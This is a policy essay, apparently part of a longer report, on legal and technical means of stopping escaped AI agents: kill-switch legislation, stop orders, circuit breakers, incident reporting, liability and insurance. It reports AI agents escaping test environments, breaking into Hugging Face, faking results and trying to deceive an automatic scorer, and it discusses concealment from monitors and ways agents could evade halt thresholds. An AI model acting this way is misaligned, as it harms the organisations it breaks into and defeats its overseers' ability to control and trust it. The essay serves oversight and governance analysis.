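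OpenAI emailed Services Australia 52 days after linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It may have spent some of that time finding the Services Australia incident, since it was searching through millions of past runs. But once a developer has found such a breach, it can send a warning quickly and add the details later.

Other developers' agents have also misbehaved. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI. In October Cohere, an AI company that competes with Alibaba, said that a model from the Chinese company had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a closed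 test.

According to Reuters, AI companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework under which it would lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later, about two-thirds of its known incidents were still not public, according to California's figures.

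## Proposed halts, stop orders and reporting rules for AI agents

When its agents escaped in July 2026, OpenAI alone decided whether and when to stop them. Several proposals would take part of that decision away from developers. Under a stop order, a government tells a company to slow or shut down a model. Other proposals rely on automatic halts or on reporting duties. Few of these rules are law yet, and some would work much too slowly to limit an incident like the one in July.

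### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from answering requests, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down.

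The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order through CISA, the agency that is due to receive cyber incident reports under CIRCIA. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these events would count if it happened outside a test:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
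- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. CISA would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to respond in steps: slowing the model or limiting its users and computing power, disabling a particular capability, suspending the model, and finally shutting it down. Services that depend on the model could move to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself because the bill gives the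 government no direct access to its servers.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The request would fail automatically if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue from the model. But officials could impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, so during an emergency they could only threaten one.

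Congressman Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill in 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but it had stalled by 20 September (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026). ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes rival bills from September, including one that would have a federal agency write standards for controlling agents. It also reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act.

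### How soon an order could arrive

The bill gives a company 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. It sets no deadline for the secretary to decide on an order, and the company would have to confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". The secretary could therefore issue an order within minutes if officials already knew what was happening, but the bill does little to help them find out.

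OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. A 15-day reporting period starting that day would have ended on 4 August, 22 days after the agents' last recorded action there. Even a period starting with the alert of 27 June would have ended on 12 July, the day after the agents first obtained confidential data.

This supports the objection that the harm comes before the order, which is true by definition for the trigger based on deaths or damage. The other triggers could allow an earlier response, since an agent that hides its actions from a monitor may not have hurt anyone yet. But usually only the developer could see this, and would have 15 days to tell the government.

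Some supporters describe a broader power than the bill contains. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in the passage about responding in steps, and the secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. Congress could extend the power to imminent incidents, but that would make mistaken orders more likely.

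In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety.

The sponsors' best argument is that no current rule requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervention. OpenAI needed ten days from its alert on 19 July to find and shut down every version of the model involved, which suggests that developers can't take this ability for granted. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the bill, adds that a developer who spots a problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to stop it. A duty to prepare could shorten both delays. But the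 bill requires no drills, and its audits would happen only after an order.

The bill might not have covered the July break-in. Covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. The government could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. That may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly, and it weakens Reason's complaint that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

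### A stop order in June 2026

The US government had already used export control law to stop two AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that British users lost access without warning.

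The department could act before any incident, because its concern was that hackers might use the models to find weaknesses in other systems. Small Wars Journal summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over these models but no coherent standard for using it. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide a standard and a way to appeal. It would not clearly replace the export power, so officials might still use that older power if they found the Act's triggers too narrow.

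### Who decides, and what goes off

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, ask who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The House bill names the official who would trigger it and lists the grounds for doing so. It is less clear what would have to be shut off, because an agent consists of more than its model.

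Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, explains that a program called a harness gives an AI model its instructions, memory and tools. If one company's model stops responding, the harness can send the same task to another company's model. Nguyen says a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere. In his view, the only certain way to stop it would be to shut down the whole internet.

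That is a difficulty with agents that outsiders run on their own computers. It matters less when the developer controls the machines, as OpenAI did in July. Cutting off customers would have achieved nothing in that case, because the agents were running inside OpenAI's own research network. An effective order would have to identify the running programs and the passwords they hold, as well as the model.

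Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an existing product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Axios also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would run only with valid authorisation. A regulator could then cut off an agent's computing power without finding its code, but only on machines that contained such chips.

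A broad shutdown would also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses could lose essential workflows overnight if a model became unavailable. Smaller firms are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

People also disagree about who should control the switch. FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026) reports that Greg Farough of the Free Software Foundation objects to giving AI companies central power over other people's computing. He was responding to an 18 September order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that asked experts to advise within two months on strengthening the state's AI laws. The options included a compulsory kill switch.

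### Limits on AI trading

In finance, the Bank of England is considering halts that would apply to a whole market. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents might respond to the same event in the same way and make a volatile market worse. She asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". She proposed no threshold. She also said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes.

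Existing stock market halts would stop some crashes caused by AI, because falling prices trigger them, whatever the reason for the sales. A halt aimed only at AI agents would let everyone else keep trading, including buyers who could slow the fall. But an exchange would have to know which orders came from agents, and firms would have an incentive to disguise them. If many agents normally placed buy orders, halting them all could also deepen the fall.

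The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to test in simulations which features of agents' design make them trade alike. Breeden said this work could also explore whether guardrails are needed. For now, she said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

British MPs had accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). The Bank rejected that description in a letter (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In September its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). He wanted rigorous testing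 first and then "credible points of intervention" (The National, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, 2026). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was still examining how agents at different firms might amplify volatility (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

### Slowing agents before stopping them

Agents also deal with one another outside financial markets, for example by passing on tasks or buying services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes circuit breakers for networks of such agents. The agents would trade in a controlled market with monitored links to the outside world.

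When a measure of risk crossed its threshold, the system would first act locally, for example by raising the cost of transactions or limiting how many requests a particular group of agents could make. If that wasn't enough, it could pause all non-essential activity across the network. Overseers would examine the anomaly, and full operation would resume only after they had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. OpenAI had no such condition for restarting its tests on 7 July.

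Slowing agents can give people much more time to respond. Suppose a harmful exchange of messages doubles every minute, and a person needs 30 minutes to assess the alarm. Without intervention, the exchange could double 30 times in that period and grow about a billionfold, if there were enough agents. If the circuit breaker immediately cut the agents' speed to a tenth, the exchange would double only three times and grow eightfold. A false alarm would delay the agents, but they would not lose any work.

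A halt must also reach work that an agent has passed to others, because pausing only the original agent could leave its copies working. Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to be able to track and stop delegated tasks. They would also let some automated systems order a stop, because people may react too slowly.

Another option is to make each transaction wait a fixed time before it takes effect. Like the timelocks in blockchain programs, the wait helps only if someone or something checks the transaction in the meantime. Suppose agents request 600 payments an hour, each payment goes through after an hour, and staff can check 60 an hour. They will check only 10% of the payments in time. If every payment must instead wait for approval, the backlog grows by 540 payments an hour.

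Reviewing only large payments would be more practical. If one payment in 20 is large enough to need review, staff would have 30 an hour to examine. An agent could evade the rule by splitting a large payment, so the rule would also have to limit the agent's total spending over a longer period.

### What would trigger a halt

A stock market halt can use a fall in a share index because everyone accepts the index as a measure of the market. AI agents have no equivalent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest several possible measures:

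- a rapid increase in transactions between agents
- one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources
- the rate at which agents create new tools or new agents
- a sudden rise in success on standard tests of ability

Each of these can also have a harmless cause, such as more customers or a better model. Speed alone would be a poor measure, because OpenAI's agents would probably have stayed under a limit loose enough for ordinary business. At their busiest, they averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds at Hugging Face, while Knight Capital's faulty router made about 1,500 trades a second.

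In a closed test, a better trigger for a halt is an event that should never happen. No agent in OpenAI's hacking test was supposed to reach the internet, so a single connection could have triggered a halt more than three days before the breach of Hugging Face.

Agents that work for customers are harder to monitor this way, since they have good reasons to visit new websites and log in to accounts. Suppose a monitor checks a million tasks a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, or 100 a day. If a serious incident happens once every ten days, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. A complete shutdown after each alarm would be intolerable, but briefly slowing the agent involved might be acceptable.

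Nobody has yet shown that such triggers work across a large network of agents. Tomašev and colleagues present a design for future networks and call for prototypes to find out which versions work. The Bank's simulations may show when trading agents behave alike. To set a threshold, a regulator would also need to know how often halts would be mistaken and whether agents would learn to stay just below the limit.

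### Reporting deadlines for AI developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Developers can also sign an EU code of practice to show how they will comply with the AI Act. The rules differ on when the reporting period begins.

| Rule | The clock starts when | Status in late November 2026 |
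|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | In force |
| RAISE Act | The developer knows, or has good grounds to believe, that an incident occurred | Enacted but not yet in effect |
| EU AI Act | No fixed period; the developer must report "without undue delay" | In force |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Voluntary |
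| AI Kill Switch Act | The company becomes aware of a covered incident | Proposed |

New York gives developers less time to report incidents than California ordinarily does. California has a second, much shorter deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code also allows less time for the worst incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

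Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computer system on day 0. The developer's staff notice strange network traffic on day 3, and on day 12 they establish that their agent caused the traffic and that patients were harmed. The following table shows the deadlines under two common time limits, counted from each of those days.

| Time allowed | If the clock starts on day 3 | If it starts on day 12 |
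|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, as in CIRCIA | Day 6 | Day 15 |
| 15 days, as in the AI Kill Switch Act | Day 18 | Day 27 |

Under SB 53, the developer could argue that it discovered odd traffic on day 3 but the incident itself only on day 12. New York's reporting period could start in between, once the staff had good grounds to believe that a reportable incident had occurred. Under the EU code, the period would start once they had connected the traffic to their own model and knew or reasonably suspected that it had caused serious harm, which could be as early as day 3. The AI Act itself gives no date, so a cautious developer would send a short notice soon after day 3 and add the explanation later.

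Agents working at the pace recorded at Hugging Face on 11 July would have taken about 23,000 actions in the three days before anyone noticed. A report would mainly help the authorities warn other hospitals or issue a stop order.

Many incidents also fall outside these duties. Most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, so an agent could escape and steal data without causing a reportable incident. A lower threshold would reveal more near misses but also produce more reports of harmless incidents.

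These duties require the developer to report to governments, but not to warn the organisation its agent broke into. Services Australia needed that warning in June 2026. A separate duty could require the developer to notify victims as soon as it identifies them, without waiting for anyone to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to a regulator.

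## Whether liability after the harm can restrain AI agents

Courts act long after an AI agent has finished, but the prospect of liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm, could make a developer more careful before it starts the agent. The effect depends on how much the developer could lose, how likely that loss is, and whether someone who can change what the agent does faces that risk.

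### What a company will spend on safety

Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a harm L by Δp. The precaution is worth taking if

c < Δp × L

A company that considers only its own money takes it if

c < q × Δp × min(L, A)

where q is the probability that a court holds the company liable once the harm has happened, A is the value of the company's assets, and min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A.

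*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the effect of limited assets. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes this problem from harm by people who are never caught, which lowers q instead.

Suppose a developer with $1 billion has an agent that could cause $10 billion of harm. A precaution that would cut the chance of that harm by one percentage point is worth up to $100 million.

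| Situation | Most the developer will spend on the precaution |
|---|---|
| Certain liability and ample assets | $100 million |
| 50% chance of liability, ample assets | $50 million |
| Certain liability, assets of $1 billion | $10 million |
| 50% chance of liability, assets of $1 billion | $5 million |
| The same, with payment five years later | $3.1 million |

The last row assumes that the developer discounts future payments by 10% a year, so a penalty five years away keeps about 62% of its deterrent effect. The 38% lost to delay is less than the half lost to uncertain liability or the nine-tenths lost to limited assets. At that discount rate, a penalty would have to come more than seven years late to lose half its effect. Navinder Sarao was arrested almost five years after the Flash Crash, far too late to interrupt anything, but his arrest could still warn other traders.

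Delay matters more to a company racing its rivals. If it discounts the future by 30% a year, a penalty five years away counts for only 27% as much as the same penalty today. A court can offset some of this discount by adding interest.

The formula also leaves out the company's own losses, which gave Knight Capital a far stronger reason for care than the penalty did. OpenAI's agents did much of their damage to another company, and in such cases deterrence depends more on the threat of liability.

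A company's incentive to take care also depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that negligence gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, taking it would reduce the developer's expected payments from $10 million to $5 million, so the developer would spend up to $5 million on it. Under negligence, the developer would spend up to $10 million, because taking the precaution would eliminate those payments. This works only if a court can determine which precautions were reasonable, which is difficult with a new technology.

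### Developers, deployers and the agents themselves

The developer can retrain a model, restrict its tools and decide how to test it. In July 2026 OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, so the threat of liability would have fallen on the company best able to prevent the break-in. A start-up that built an equally dangerous agent could not pay $10 billion. A large developer might be able to, and the main weakness of liability as a restraint would then be uncertainty about whether the developer would be held liable.

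A deployer is a business or person that puts an agent to work. Courts can hold deployers responsible. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) cites a tribunal that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot. A deployer can limit an agent's access to accounts and data but usually can't retrain the model.

A recent American ruling may shift responsibility towards users. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent carries out tasks on Amazon's website for customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that on 4 August a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary order against the agent. The court considered Amazon unlikely to win under federal or Californian computer-crime law, because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says that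 in other cases, who accessed the website may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts it. If courts apply this reasoning widely, developers will face less liability for some intrusions and users will face more, though users will often have fewer assets and less control over the model.

An AI agent has no assets to lose, and a penalty could deter it only if it predicted the penalty and acted differently to avoid it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected an automatic scorer to examine how they had obtained their answers, and they tried to learn how to deceive it. People also hide misconduct when they expect punishment, but a court can at least fine or imprison them. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model without relying on a threat. These measures change or remove the model after the act, so people must have the incentive to use them early.

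### Whether prosecutors could charge a developer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American law against hacking. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under it. He compared the attack with the early Morris worm, which had also been "an experiment that escaped the lab".

The difficulty is proving intent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company may be reckless if it gives a capable model a hacking task, turns off its safeguards and leaves it a route to the Internet. That reasonably describes OpenAI's test. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional, because recklessness is enough only for the damage.

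Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in which the damage was unintended or happened without further human direction. In 1991 an appeals court upheld a conviction over the Morris worm. In 2021 another court found that a customer had adequately alleged intent in a suit against Porsche over a remote software update that damaged a car's system. In both cases, though, somebody had deliberately sent software to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried, inadequately, to keep its agents away from such machines. This difference is probably the best answer to Schneier's question.

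A prosecutor might instead rely on the agents' recorded reasoning, which contains plans to break in. The court would then have to treat a model's plan as the company's intent, and Cohen and colleagues say no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. Such records could also be evidence against intent. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. According to Techdirt, some of the instructions told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems.

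President Trump ordered the Attorney General on 2 June to give priority to CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order can put more prosecutors on such cases, but they still have to prove every element of the crime.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. This would let prosecutors focus on what the developer knew and did. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a strict-liability offence, which would require no proof of intent or carelessness, and compares it with the rules for chemical companies whose products leak into rivers. It also gives the counter-argument that researchers are already trying to make their systems safe. A strict-liability offence would punish careful developers as well as careless ones, so an offence of reckless release seems fairer, though harder to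 prove.

When a company has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, criminal law may still deter people who would otherwise risk only money, because they fear prison, though Shavell notes that imprisonment is costly for society. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular manager was at fault. That would be hard for the events of June and July, because OpenAI's account describes decisions by on-call staff, incident leaders and several teams.

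### The first lawsuits over escaped agents

On 29 September 2026 a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the case appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. LASST seeks no damages, but wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

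LASST relies partly on AB 316, a California law under which a company can't defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. In the deterrence model, such a law raises q by removing a possible excuse, but LASST must still prove the rest of its case. LASST says it has a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. That injury is much less direct than the one suffered by Hugging Face, which is not a party to the case.

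LASST alleges a breach of the same California anti-hacking law that the appeals court considered in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. The court's decision may not help OpenAI much, because no outside customer had given OpenAI's agents their task.

California's November lawsuit asks a court to treat OpenAI's testing as unfair competition and as a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the state wants the company to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. These measures would do more to prevent a repeat than an order simply to obey the hacking laws.

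The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The two named defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its business. The total would depend heavily on what the court counted as a violation:

| If each of these were a violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
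| Agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Action that Hugging Face recovered | 17,600 | $88 million |

The first two totals are smaller than Knight's $12 million penalty. The court might also count misleading statements to customers, which could produce a much larger figure. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges. The profit from an internal research test may be hard to calculate because the test has no customers.

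At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida's lawsuit names both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. These lawsuits concern the chatbot's effects on its users, so they will not settle who is responsible when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer.

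### Strict liability and punitive damages

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares advanced AI development with blasting or keeping a tiger. The law makes people pay for harm from such activities even if they took reasonable care. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two weaknesses in current American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can award only limited punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for the harm.

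One objection to strict liability is that it may not make AI safer. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) argues that it may be impossible to find and correct the design defect that made a system misbehave. But strict liability also affects whether a company undertakes an activity at all. A developer that couldn't make a hacking test safe would have to weigh the test's value against the harm it might have to pay for. Under a negligence rule, a developer that had taken reasonable care could run the test without having to pay for the harm.

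Limited assets are a bigger obstacle. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay for that risk in advance.

Suppose a developer's work carries a 1% annual chance of an incident that costs $100 million and a 0.01% annual chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The catastrophe adds $100 million a year to expected harm, but a developer with $50 billion can expect to lose only $5 million a year from it. To make the developer bear the other $95 million, a court would have to award punitive damages of $9.5 billion after each smaller incident, or 95 times the actual harm.

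Critics worry that a developer would then prevent the small incidents without reducing the danger of a large one. In the example, the developer could halve its expected punitive damages by blocking the websites its agents most often attack, even if a catastrophe remained just as likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts the problem and replies that the damages formula should give heavy weight to how closely the particular harm is tied to the catastrophic risk.

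Punitive damages would push incentives in the right direction, but courts would need a number that nobody can yet measure. A possible award of $9.5 billion would also give a developer a strong reason to conceal a $100 million incident, and concealment would lower q. Punitive damages would therefore need to be paired with strict reporting duties.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can help when a developer has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. If the developer with $1 billion had to buy $10 billion of cover, and the insurer could see whether it had taken the precaution, taking it would lower the fair premium by $50 million. The developer would then spend up to $50 million on the precaution instead of $5 million. But $50 million is still only half of what the precaution is worth, because the insurer also pays only when a court holds the developer liable.

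Compulsory insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to take care if the insurer can't see how careful the developer is, because the developer no longer risks its own assets and extra care doesn't lower its premium. Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Insurers can usually check whether a company has installed a device more easily than they can check how its staff behave. An insurer could confirm that a test network shuts down when an agent reaches the Internet, but it would struggle to predict whether staff would dismiss an alert, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. It could therefore refuse cover to any developer without an automatic shutdown.

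Insurers also have limited money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) suggests that they could cover most or all of about $20 billion in damages. For disasters that the commercial market can't cover, it proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums that reflect the risk. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Such requirements would apply even to a small company if it had a powerful model, but someone would first have to measure the model's capabilities reliably.

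### Safety rules before the act

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates advanced AI. The deterrence model supports their view where harm could exceed a company's assets. A regulator can require a $100 million precaution from a company that would otherwise spend $5 million, and can do so before any harm occurs, without having to prove who caused it.

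The usual objection to regulation is that regulators know less than developers about which precautions work. This is a serious problem for rules about how to train a model, but less serious for a rule that a closed test must stop when an agent leaves it, because a regulator can write that rule without special knowledge of the model. Shavell also points out that a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may still run too many dangerous tests.

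Regulation and liability can work together. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* describes a proposal for the government to certify AI systems. Certified companies would be protected from most lawsuits, while uncertified companies would face strict liability. This would give companies a strong reason to seek certification but little reason to make their systems safer than it requires, so the protection should probably lapse when a developer learns of a danger that the certification process did not cover.

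The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make lawsuits easier to win, but has since withdrawn it. The proposal included a presumption, rebuttable by the defendant, that the AI had caused the harm. If this raised q from 50% to 90% in the earlier example, a developer with ample assets would spend up to $90 million on the precaution instead of $50 million.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

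Developers could also train agents to refuse illegal actions, an approach known as law-following AI. Such an agent would check that each step is legal before taking it, at the same speed as it acts. This could prevent an intrusion that no court or regulator would have time to interrupt.

The main difficulty is that agents may not follow the law reliably. OpenAI's agents had already broken the rules of their test, and a model that disregards a test's rules might also disregard the law. An agent can also break the law by misjudging its situation. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, so they could have followed the law perfectly within it while breaking into real companies.

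Many violations, however, are easy to recognise without legal expertise, such as using a stranger's stolen password. A developer could train an agent to stop and ask whenever it finds one, even in a supposed simulation. That training would interfere with hacking tests, which may require agents to use such passwords, so the developer would still need a secure network for those tests. Liability could give the developer a reason to pay for both the training and the network, whether or not a penalty can deter the model itself.
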